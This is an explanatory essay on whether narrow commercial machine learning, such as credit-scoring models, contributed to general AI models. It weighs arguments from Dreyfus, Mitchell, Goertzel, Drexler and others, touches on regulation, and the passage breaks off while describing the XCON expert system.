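# Narrow commercial machine learning and the path to advanced AI

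## What narrow analytics are and what it would mean for them to lead to advanced AI

Narrow analytics systems are statistical or machine-learning models that each make one kind of prediction from one kind of business data. One might predict whether a borrower will repay, another whether a card payment is fraudulent, and another when a pump will fail. Companies have run them for decades, mostly where customers don't see them. General models do many kinds of intellectual work without a separate design for each, and the leading examples in 2026 are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both kinds of system are called artificial intelligence and learn from data, but these similarities don't show that one grew out of the other. That depends on what narrow analytics contributed to general models, which could be methods, money and hardware, or habits in the firms that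 used the older systems.

Credit scoring is an old example of narrow analytics, and its arithmetic is simple. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) dates quantitative credit scoring to 1941, when Durand applied a statistical sorting method to instalment loans. By the 1990s lenders had settled on logistic regression, which regulated retail lenders still use.

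### A loan-scoring model in small numbers

Suppose a lender records three facts about each applicant: debt payments as a percentage of income, late payments in the past two years, and years in the current job. Each fact is a column and each past loan is a row, with a final column for the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a loan repaid). Data in this layout are known as tabular data. Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

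z = −4.0 + 0.04 × debt share + 0.8 × late payments − 0.1 × years in job

The sum z can be any number, so a second formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability of default. Three invented applicants come out as follows.

| Applicant | Debt share | Late payments | Years in job | z | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
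| A | 25% | 0 | 5 | −3.5 | 2.9% | Lend |
| B | 35% | 1 | 4 | −2.2 | 10.0% | Lend |
| C | 40% | 2 | 1 | −0.9 | 28.9% | Refuse |

A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the model gives the highest possible probability to the outcomes the lender recorded on past loans. Each weight is easy to interpret. With a weight of 0.8 on late payments, one more late payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2 (e^0.8), whatever else is on the application.

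The model outputs only a probability, so the lender needs a cut-off to turn it into a decision, and sets that cut-off by comparing what a repaid loan earns with what a default costs. If a repaid loan earns 600 and a default costs 4,400, the lender breaks even when the probability of default, p, satisfies 600 × (1 − p) = 4,400 × p, which gives p = 12%. Lending to B yields an expected profit of about 100, and lending to C an expected loss of about 845. Real tables have more columns than this one. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes a widely used Taiwanese dataset that covers 30,000 card holders and includes age, education and six months of bills and repayments.

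*A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) points out that it is a mistake to judge such a model by the share of its predictions that are correct, because defaults are rare and a missed default costs far more than a false alarm. In one public dataset of Taiwanese companies, only 3.2% went bankrupt. A model that predicted no bankruptcies at all would be useless, even though it would be right 96.8% of the time.

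Analysts therefore prefer AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, not on the cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random defaulter above a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters had scores of 29% and 8%, and three borrowers who repaid had 3%, 5% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a borrower who repaid, and the defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

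Logistic regression doesn't capture how one input changes the effect of another unless an analyst notices the pattern and adds a column for the combination. In the formula above, a late payment adds 0.8 to z whether the applicant has held the job for a month or for twenty years, even if late payments are a bad sign in new employees and mean little in settled ones.

Gradient-boosted trees find such combinations without that help. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (any late payments? under two years in the job?) that sorts loans into groups. The procedure starts from the same guess for every past loan, say the overall default rate of 10%. The error is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a loan that defaulted and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for one that was repaid. The first tree groups loans with similar errors, and the procedure moves each group's score part of the way towards correcting its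 error, which raises the score for late payers in new jobs and lowers it for most others. A second tree does the same with the remaining errors. After a hundred rounds or more, the score is the sum of many small corrections. *CredWise* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, attributes the method to Friedman in 2001 and its popular fast implementation, XGBoost, to Chen and Guestrin in 2016.

How much the trees gain depends on the data. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on 19 public credit datasets. The trees had an average AUROC of 0.785, against 0.725 for logistic regression, and were ahead on 14 of the 19. But three of the datasets come from a single sample of Polish companies and account for about 60% of the total margin. Over the other 16, the average advantage is nearer 0.03. This is roughly in line with a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, cited in *Interpretable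 hybrid credit scoring*, which found that combining many models adds 0.03 to 0.05. Logistic regression was slightly ahead where fewer than 300 past loans had known outcomes. Liashkov and colleagues work at zypl.ai, a company with its own credit-data products, and they tuned neither method, so the figures are a rough guide.

An improvement of a few hundredths in AUROC can be worth a lot to a large lender. But a bank can show a regulator the list of weights in a linear model, and it has no equivalent list for a model made of several hundred trees. This is ordinary progress in narrow analytics. The new model ranks the same borrowers better, using the same outcome data, but it is harder to explain, and the improvement doesn't make it able to do any other task.

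### How a general model differs

A general model starts from text, and usually from images and computer code as well. The common design is the transformer, a type of neural network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then calculates how much weight to give every earlier token when updating the current one, and combines their numbers in those proportions, a process called attention. For example, in the fragment "The bank refused the loan because the applicant had missed two", the numbers at the final position carry information from "loan" and "missed" by the last layer, and the network assigns a high probability to "payments" as the next token and a low one to "buses".

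Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the network is trained to predict the next token across an enormous and varied body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly changes billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to lower the penalty.

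The loan model's logistic regression minimises the same penalty as a language model, and the last step of a typical language model is in effect a logistic regression with tens of thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. This resemblance exists because both fields drew on statistics. It does not show that lenders' models led to language models.

The large difference is in what a model has to learn to make its predictions. A model trained on a column of defaults can learn about defaults, but a language model's single set of parameters has to capture something about law, physics and programming to predict the next token in a court judgment, a physics solution and a working program. Further training then turns the predictor into a useful assistant. People supply examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass a test or that raters prefer. The model's parameters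 normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still respond differently to new instructions and examples. This capacity is known as in-context learning, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes from training. The user states the task in words, and it may be one that nobody at the laboratory listed.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports test results that include three working electronic devices designed from scratch, solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics, and a formalized proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI designed its GPT-6.2 Astra for jobs such as building a valuation workbook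 or drafting an investment memo. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. Apart from the index ranking, these are the companies' own claims.

### What "narrow" and "general" mean

Textbooks define a narrow system as one confined to a single task or domain. The loan model fits this definition easily, but large language models fit it badly, because "language" is a single domain only if a domain can include most office work.

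Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rejects this definition for that reason and proposes that a system is narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever its circumstances change in a way that matters. The loan model is narrow because, when interest rates jump and the old pattern of defaults no longer holds, it keeps producing its old answers until an analyst refits it. Kriuk also counts most foundation models (models that developers train once on broad data for use in many tasks) as narrow, because somebody must rewrite the prompt, retrain the model or change the documents it draws on. On this definition, narrowness is a matter of degree, and a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten.

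He also offers a formula for the opposite quality, adaptivity:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings that people must choose to use the system on a typical task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. A system that needs 10 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95% as well, scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The index is crude, as Kriuk says, because a one-line instruction and a six-month rebuild can each count as one intervention.

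The two definitions classify foundation models limited to one domain differently. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested several that work only on tables. Developers pretrain these models on large collections of tables, many of them synthetic. A bank then supplies its own past loans with known outcomes, alongside new applications, and the model returns predictions without any change to its parameters. Two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results among 33 methods across 14 loan-default datasets, though nobody had tuned them for the task. Their lead was largest when there was little data or defaults were rare.

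By the textbook definition, such a model is narrow because it only fills in a missing column. It cannot, for example, write the letter refusing a loan. It can be used across industries, though, since a hospital or a factory could also give it a table. A model pretrained on patients' medical histories does the reverse, making many kinds of predictions within one industry. By Kriuk's definition, the tabular model is much less narrow than the logistic regression, because it needs no refitting and almost no settings for a new loan portfolio. People still have to decide what counts as a default, which columns to include and where to set the cut-off.

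The meaning of "general" is no more settled. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's long-standing goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the September launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, and left it to users to decide whether the model qualified.

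Scope is the more useful measure for asking whether one kind of system led to the other. If most language models are narrow, as Kriuk holds, then the loan scorer and GPT-6.2 Astra belong to the same class, and the question makes little sense. Classifying systems by scope separates the two without having to settle whether artificial general intelligence has arrived. By this measure, a general model is one that does many kinds of cognitive work without a separate build for each. Kriuk's measure is still useful for asking how much human labour a firm saves when it moves from one kind of system to the other.

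### Three links and a test

There are three ways in which a narrow system could have helped to bring general models about, or into use.

A technical link exists when developers of general models use a method, a trained model or data from a narrow system. For example, an insurer's statisticians might have trouble training a large network on claims and find a procedure that halves the number of training steps. A language-model laboratory might then use their published procedure for pretraining.

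In a resource link, narrow analytics contribute to advanced AI through money, chips, software or staff. Suppose a supermarket chain buys ten thousand processors to forecast yoghurt sales. The chipmaker spends the profit on a faster design, and an AI laboratory later trains its models on the new chips. The supermarket's order helped pay for the laboratory's hardware, even though the laboratory used no ideas from the forecasting work.

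An adoption link exists when a firm's earlier work with narrow analytics helps it adopt general models faster. For example, a regional bank might have had to clean up its customer records and appoint a committee to check its scoring model. Ten years later, it wants a general model to draft credit reports. Because it already has usable records and people who know how to test a model, it has one working in three months, while a rival needs a year. This link explains which firms use general models and how soon, but it affects the development of those models only indirectly, through the revenue from customers like the bank.

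Each type of link leaves different evidence. Technical links should show up in papers, code and researchers' careers, and resource links in accounts and purchase orders. Adoption links are harder to establish, because well-managed firms may take up every new technology quickly, even if their experience with the old one contributed nothing.

Influence can also run the other way, through an import of methods, in which a narrow product adopts techniques from general AI research. The tabular models above are an example. Baesens and colleagues describe using attention on tables as a natural next step after its success with text and other unstructured data. A bank's use of such a model in 2026 may therefore look like a step toward general AI when the bank is benefiting from general AI research.

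A link between a narrow system and general models may have made no difference, so the test for every case is whether general models would have come at about the same time, and in about the same form, without that system. "The same form" means, roughly, large transformers pretrained on broad data. A delay of a few months would matter little, but a delay of five years would matter a great deal. If a university group was about to publish the insurer's training procedure anyway, the technical link is real, but general models would still have come at about the same time without the insurer. The supermarket's order is harder to judge. Any single buyer of processors is replaceable, but if the forecasting departments of a thousand companies kept the chipmaker in business, removing all of them at once could change the answer. The test therefore has to cover both the individual system and the line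 of business it belonged to.

A narrow system does not pass the test merely by coming before advanced AI. Critics of AI forecasts use the term "first-step fallacy" for the alleged error of counting any success on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence, and the test guards against a historical version of that error. Without the three-column loan model, for example, logistic regression would still exist, because lenders took it from statisticians. No laboratory used the lender's weights or loan records, and a model of that size needs no special hardware, so general models would have arrived at the same time. The lender could claim at most an adoption link, if running the model made it a quicker or better user of general AI afterwards.

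## The arguments for and against a continuum from narrow to general AI

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether narrow and general AI form a continuum, and they have used the word for two separate claims. The first is that every system, from a loan scorer up to a person and beyond, has a place on a single scale of intelligence. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that work on systems low on the scale brings researchers closer to building systems high on it.

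The scale has an exact mathematical form. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, describes a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who score a system by the reward it would earn across every environment that a computer program can describe, with more weight on simple environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V(π, μ) is the reward the system can expect there, between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all such environments. Nobody can compute it in full, but a toy version might have three environments of 3, 5 and 10 bits, with weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in all three scores about 0.079, eighty times as much.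 Both are on the same scale, but the specialist can't move up it by improving at its own task, because it already earns full reward there.

Legg and Hutter are also among the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which places present and future systems on a "continuum of machine intelligence". *Toward the Starting Line* (Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie, 2017) accepts an even wider scale, with inanimate objects, living things and every kind of intelligence on one spectrum, but denies that step-by-step progress in the AI of its day would reach general intelligence without a new starting point. For narrow analytics, the argument that matters is whether such progress can lead to general intelligence, not whether all systems fit on one scale.

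### The first-step fallacy

The case against a continuum from narrow to general AI began with machine translation. In the early 1950s programmers easily built mechanical dictionaries, which swapped words in one language for words in another, and many of them concluded that a working translator was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this an illusion. He wrote that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. By the mid-1960s five US government agencies had spent about $20 million on the research, and a National Academy of Sciences committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who tells this story in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), credits Bar-Hillel with naming the error the "fallacy of the successful first step".

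In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quotes the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who admitted that existing programs were at the low end of a continuum of intelligence but knew of no reason why researchers should never reach the human level. Dreyfus replied that there was no single continuum and sorted intelligent activity into four areas. Simple association, such as looking up a word, suits a computer, and so do simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, because every item has a fixed meaning. Chess has fixed rules but too many possible games to check them all, and he expected little progress there. Everyday activity, including the use of natural language, depends on context that nobody has spelled out, and his table lists no suitable programs for it.

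Dreyfus wrote in a footnote that programs that imitate investment banking have no bearing on artificial intelligence. In his view, they show only that part of the banker's job was stereotyped enough to write down as rules, and the intelligence went into discovering those rules. The objection applies less well to loan scoring, where an algorithm fits the weights to data, although people still set up the problem.

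Dreyfus's argument has a logical part and an empirical part, and one has held up better than the other. The logical part is that early successes are a biased sample, because people start with what is easy. If a team solves the easiest 60 of 100 problems in a year, that doesn't show it will solve the other 40 in eight months. Feigenbaum and Feldman had also defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, which assumes that a path to the goal exists. By that definition, Dreyfus remarked in his book, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Forty years later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he made the point more exactly by saying that first-step thinking assumes a successful last step.

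The empirical part of Dreyfus's argument is that human intelligence relies on abilities no digital computer could have. People use cues they aren't attending to, tell the essential from the inessential, and tolerate ambiguity. Dreyfus concluded that computers were near the limit of what they could do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, thought this reasoning proved far too much, and ridiculed the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play table tennis. Papert had the stronger case, since digital computers now play chess and Go better than any person, and large language models handle ordinary language in context. But Dreyfus was right about his main target, the attempt to write intelligence down as explicit rules, because language models were not built that way. Alpcan and colleagues observe that researchers who work on neural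 networks have received his views more warmly than those who worked on symbols and logic.

The history of machine translation, the original example, does not fully fit either side's argument. Mechanical dictionaries did not develop into good translators. Good machine translation eventually came from deep neural networks, a different technique, much as Bar-Hillel's warning would suggest. But when researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, they tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, and it became the common design of general models. Work on one narrow task therefore did supply a central method of general AI, and it was the same task Dreyfus had used as his model of a false start. However, translation is a language task with training sentences on any subject, so it is much broader than loan scoring.

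### Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived the argument for the era of deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions, and the first is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. When a machine does something amazing in one area, she writes, people assume the whole field has moved closer to general AI. She argues that the main obstacle to general AI is common sense, which success in one area doesn't provide. Neural networks also tend to learn shortcuts, patterns in the training data that yield correct answers for the wrong reasons and fail in new conditions.

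She gives three examples of systems that people hailed as a first step: Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; Watson, IBM's question-answering system; and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Five years on, the three systems have had very different outcomes.

Deep Blue fits her argument well. American Heritage reports that after the excitement had passed, most people took the match as proof that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. Watson is a more complicated case because it worked with language, but it did not become the basis of the leading general models either. GPT-3 did, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 and the GPT-6 models in the same line, so the people who called GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence were right on any ordinary reading.

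GPT-3 doesn't show that narrow systems lead to general ones, because it was not a narrow system like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 on a broad body of text, and it could perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. If a user typed three film reviews, each labelled "good" or "bad", and then a fourth without a label, the model would often supply the right label. If the user replaced the reviews with pairs of English and French phrases, the same model would translate.

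Few-shot learning also gave observers in 2020 a reason for optimism that they had lacked in 1997. The chess victory in 1997 was evidence of great ability at one task. GPT-3 was mediocre at most of what it did, but it was evidence of breadth because it could do many tasks that nobody had programmed individually. Mitchell's warning holds for evidence of ability at a single task, and it was a mistake to treat GPT-3 as more evidence of that kind. She did say in 2021, however, that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

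A defender of Mitchell could reply that GPT-3's success became clear only afterwards, and that a correct forecast can still rest on a bad argument. That reply is fair as a criticism of the headlines she quotes, but less fair to anyone who had looked at the few-shot results.

### Commercial pressure and the core AGI hypothesis

Peter Voss, who runs Aigo.ai, gives an economic argument against a path from narrow to general AI. In *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI*, published in Towards Data Science, he argues that a design built for one problem is usually the fastest and cheapest way to solve it, because the engineers can use any trick, whether or not it would work elsewhere. For the problems that customers currently pay for, he claims, a specialized system will always win: "a dedicated Go machine will beat an equally powerful AGI". Commercial work therefore pushes a company away from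 generality, and only a team with an unusual vision will pursue it.

His other premises are technical. Narrow systems use too many different designs and data formats for anyone to combine them. They also lack abilities he considers essential, such as learning continuously from small amounts of data, and engineers can't add these later. He does accept that fairly general designs can lead to narrow products.

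The economic premise describes the period before 2020 quite well, and Goertzel also says that until very recently every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow. But the premise has failed as a permanent rule. In the credit study by Baesens and colleagues, the best pretrained tabular models beat methods built for one dataset at a time. Customers have also turned out to want breadth. A law firm doesn't need the best summariser and a separate best translator if one subscription does both jobs adequately. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade, and describe human-level general AI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

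Voss could still argue that none of this is real general intelligence, because he requires a system to learn in real time and a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. But his claim would then be about how far language models are from a more demanding goal, and it would have little bearing on how far a fraud detector is from a language model.

The core AGI hypothesis is the most explicit statement of a break between narrow and general AI. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", formulated it in 2014. It holds that creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying systems with much narrower scope. He reports that most researchers at the annual AGI conferences, which began in 2006, have assumed some version of this hypothesis in their work.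 By contrast, people who came to the subject through the recent success of neural networks tend to expect further improvement to lead step by step to general intelligence.

The hypothesis contains three distinct premises: generality requires mechanisms that narrow systems lack, improving a narrow system doesn't produce those mechanisms, and researchers who want generality must therefore design for it from the start. The history of the field is evidence against the third. The transformer came from Google Brain, a mainstream machine-learning group, and Goertzel himself calls the rise of large language models a black swan event.

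He answers that language models are still narrow, or "closed-scope", the term he prefers. Their scope is a subset of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet. This is far broader than any one person's knowledge, which makes the models look general, but he thinks it is still closed. Humans, by contrast, regularly learn to do things that nobody knew how to do a century earlier. In 2023 he argued that incrementally improving such models would not produce human-level general intelligence with any realistic amount of computing power.

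The results of 2026 challenge that view. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Many of these reports come from the companies that built the systems, and some of the mathematics still consists only of candidate proofs. Still, a new proof can't be found on the internet before someone discovers it. Goertzel could reply that the methods used in the proof were already there, but that makes it difficult to say what a closed-scope system could never do. In any case, he places language models below his boundary along with the loan scorer, much as Kriuk's definition does, so the hypothesis leaves open how the two are related.

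### The case for accumulation

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known popular case for a route from narrow to general AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described narrow systems already at work in banking, medicine, transport and manufacturing, and expected their range to widen gradually until the result deserved the name "strong AI". His forecast also relied on faster computers and on discoveries about how the brain works, so the book would not be refuted if narrow applications turned out to have contributed little.

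The economist Robin Hanson offers a reason why accumulating narrow tools might lead to general AI. In his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly advanced AI would arrive, Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for a large collection of useful abilities and that no single insight produces it. If so, thousands of organisations would each contribute tools, and general ability would emerge gradually across the economy.

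Some later developments support Hanson. Algorithmic efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of this to many small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. But Hanson's picture also suggests that separate teams would build the separate tools. Instead, one training procedure, applied to one large body of text, enabled a single network to translate, summarise and write code. The accumulated content came from millions of human writers, and hardly any from firms that had built narrow AI.

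Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the most detailed model of how bounded systems could add up to general AI. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls it Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is the performance of a task. In his slides for a January workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he argues that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks. As developers automate those tasks, the technology improves faster, including the technology for automating the rest. Eventually, AI services become comprehensive, meaning that they can supply any new service people ask for. Drexler says the system as a whole then has general intelligence, even if every component does a limited job.

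This argument gives ordinary narrow analytics a limited role. If an insurer with 200 predictive models builds another for hail damage, it is no closer to having a system that can build the next one. A program that takes any table and delivers a working model, however, automates part of the development process. In Drexler's account, advanced AI develops through programs like this, and a loan-scoring model would matter only as one of the services they produce.

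Four years later, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his forecast in a retrospective on *Reframing Superintelligence*. He maintains that the abstract model fits reality quite well, and points to developers who use language models to generate training data for other language models. But he concedes that he had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, while one general technology now provides translation, conversation, medical answers and code. He also accepts that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be a plausible design.

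In Drexler's revised account, generality makes specialisation easier. A developer starts with a general model and adapts it to a role through further training or a suitable prompt. Voss similarly accepted that general designs could lead to narrow products, but not the reverse, although he and Drexler disagree about nearly everything else. Drexler's original idea may apply at a later stage. Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents among four possible paths from human-level AI to something far more capable. But those agents would already be general models, so this path starts after the step from narrow analytics to general AI.

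The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between continuity and a single break. They describe a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the human effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. A programmable computer spares people from building a new machine for each calculation. Machine learning lets them supply examples instead of detailed rules, and a pretrained model lets them supply far fewer examples. With an instruction-tuned language model, a request in plain words may be enough. They don't claim to know how many rungs remain, and they think researchers on one rung have been bad at predicting the next.

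A bank that replaces logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees may rank borrowers better, but it still has to train the new model for that one purpose, so the system is no more general than before. A tabular foundation model, which handles a new loan portfolio without retraining, is at least partway to the next level of generality, and its design came from language research. Narrow and general systems can therefore lie on the same continuum even if the people working on the narrower systems did nothing to build the more general ones.

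### The order in which abilities arrived

If there were a single route from narrow to general AI, abilities might be expected to arrive in a fixed order. The marketing scholars Ming-Hui Huang and Roland Rust proposed such an order in *Artificial Intelligence in Service* (2018). They distinguished four kinds of intelligence that service jobs need: mechanical, for routine, repeated tasks; analytical, for working through data by logic; intuitive, for creative problems that depend on context; and empathetic, for recognising and responding to emotions. They predicted that AI would take over tasks in that order, and suggested that workers would do well to move towards work that needs empathy.

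Huang and Rust's order describes the history of narrow business systems reasonably well. Machines took over repetitive work before statistical models took over credit decisions, and nobody expected credit models to respond to applicants' feelings. General models did not follow this order. In 2023, Drexler noted that language models could hold a conversation and play human characters with different moods and cultures. The same year, Goertzel found them surprisingly competent at commonsense ethical reasoning but limited at complex multi-step reasoning. Tasks near the top of the list were thus within reach while some analytical ones were not. The models have since improved greatly at long reasoning, to the point of research mathematics. Yet by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra still can't reliably find the right numbers in real spreadsheets and reports, a clerical task somewhere between mechanical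 and analytical.

Huang and Rust's sequence is partly defensible because they were forecasting which jobs machines would take over. A model that writes a kind letter may still not replace a nurse, because patients want a person and producing sympathetic text is different from having sympathy. But for general models, the sequence was wrong about which abilities would become technically possible first.

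The opposite sequence hasn't predicted events perfectly either. Mitchell cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that machines find it comparatively easy to match adults on intelligence tests but very hard to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. Progress in research mathematics fits the paradox, and those who cite it against optimism should have expected that progress, because if chess was easier for machines than it looked, advanced mathematics might be too. But Mitchell also lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with walking down a crowded pavement. Machines learned to converse early because they had an enormous written record of conversation to learn from. The availability of training data explains the order of events better than either ranking of human abilities.

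### What depends on the answer

Whether narrow and general AI lie on a continuum affects what people can infer from business surveys. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 3, and then reads that the share of companies using AI has doubled. If the analyst thinks this news was 80% likely whether or not human-level AI is near, the estimate stays at 25%. If the news was 80% likely if human-level AI is near and 40% likely if it isn't, the odds double to 2 to 3, and the estimate rises to 40%.

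Which of these views is right depends on what the companies adopted. For someone who follows Dreyfus or Mitchell, a thousand new fraud detectors are no evidence about timelines. Hanson would count them as weak evidence, and Drexler would mainly consider whether firms were automating the development of AI itself. Spending on any kind of AI may also matter indirectly, by increasing the resources available for advanced AI. A survey that reports one percentage for "AI" combines all these kinds of adoption.

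Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent that combination, partly by limiting computing power, while companies continue to develop tools that people can control. For this to work, regulators must be able to distinguish the permitted tools from the prohibited systems, and the tools must not develop into those systems.

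The European Union has already had to distinguish general-purpose models from others, though its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models rather than banning them. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. One exception is a model that only transcribes speech, which doesn't qualify even if its training passed the threshold, because the Act defines general-purpose models as competent at a wide range of distinct tasks.

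The line between narrow and general models is easy to draw at the extremes. Fitting a three-column loan model to 30,000 records might take ten operations per record and a thousand passes through the data, or 3 × 10^8 operations in all. The Commission's threshold is about 300 trillion times higher. The Act still covers such a model because of its use, since assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is a high-risk purpose, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Models in the middle are harder to classify, such as the tabular models that work across industries but only on tables. A regulator who looks only at the product will see a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages as narrow, even though it may run on a fully general model.

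If the critics of the continuum are right, Aguirre's distinction should be fairly stable, since improving the permitted tools would not turn them into the prohibited systems. Drexler's model poses more of a problem for the distinction. If general ability can emerge from a combination of limited services, a rule based on testing models one at a time could allow every component of a system that is general as a whole.

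### What each position predicts

The positions differ in what they lead one to expect from the history of commercial systems, as the following table sets out.

| Position | What commercial history should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First-step fallacy (Dreyfus, Mitchell) | Success at a business task stays within that task | A method refined on business data becomes important in general models |
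| Commercial pressure (Voss) | Paying customers keep products narrow, and general methods flow into them | A firm widens a narrow product into a general one because customers pay for it |
| Core AGI hypothesis (Goertzel) | General systems come from people who set out to build them, with different designs | Ordinary product teams supply the key designs |
| Accumulation (Kurzweil, Hanson) | Many industries each make a small contribution | Removing whole industries from the story changes nothing |
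| Comprehensive services (Drexler) | Systems that help to build other systems matter most | Automated development adds little, and one general model does the work |
| Ladder of generality (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Long periods of improvement on one rung, then a jump that often starts elsewhere | One product line widens smoothly from narrow to general |

Accumulation is the hardest of these to test, because if many firms each contributed a little, every case would look like a failure when examined alone. A test would also have to cover the whole line of business. The neural networks that read bank cheques and screened card payments are the most directly relevant to the first-step fallacy, because they belong to the same broad family of methods as today's language models. The profits of trading and advertising firms are relevant to the possibility that narrow AI funded general AI without contributing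 any knowledge to it, which Dreyfus and Mitchell never set out to exclude.

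## Expert systems in factories, banks and hospitals in the 1980s

Expert systems were among the first AI products that companies paid for. They imitate a specialist's decisions by applying rules that people write by hand, usually after long interviews with the specialist. They are not machine learning, because no algorithm fits the rules to past data. But they did narrow jobs in factories, banks and hospitals, and their early successes raised hopes for AI as a whole, much as the success of narrow analytics did later. Enough time has also passed to see how they turned out.

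### How XCON configured a computer

The best-known expert system was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose their own parts, so most orders were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 system had about 90 components, including cabinets and cables, and customers often left out something essential. Technical editors at DEC checked each order and drew a plan for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried and failed to automate this work with ordinary programs.

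Each rule in XCON consists of a list of conditions and an action. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, translates one of them into English. Slightly simplified, it runs:

*If the current task is putting modules into a box, and the next module connects terminals to the computer, and that module has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check whether there is panel space for it.*

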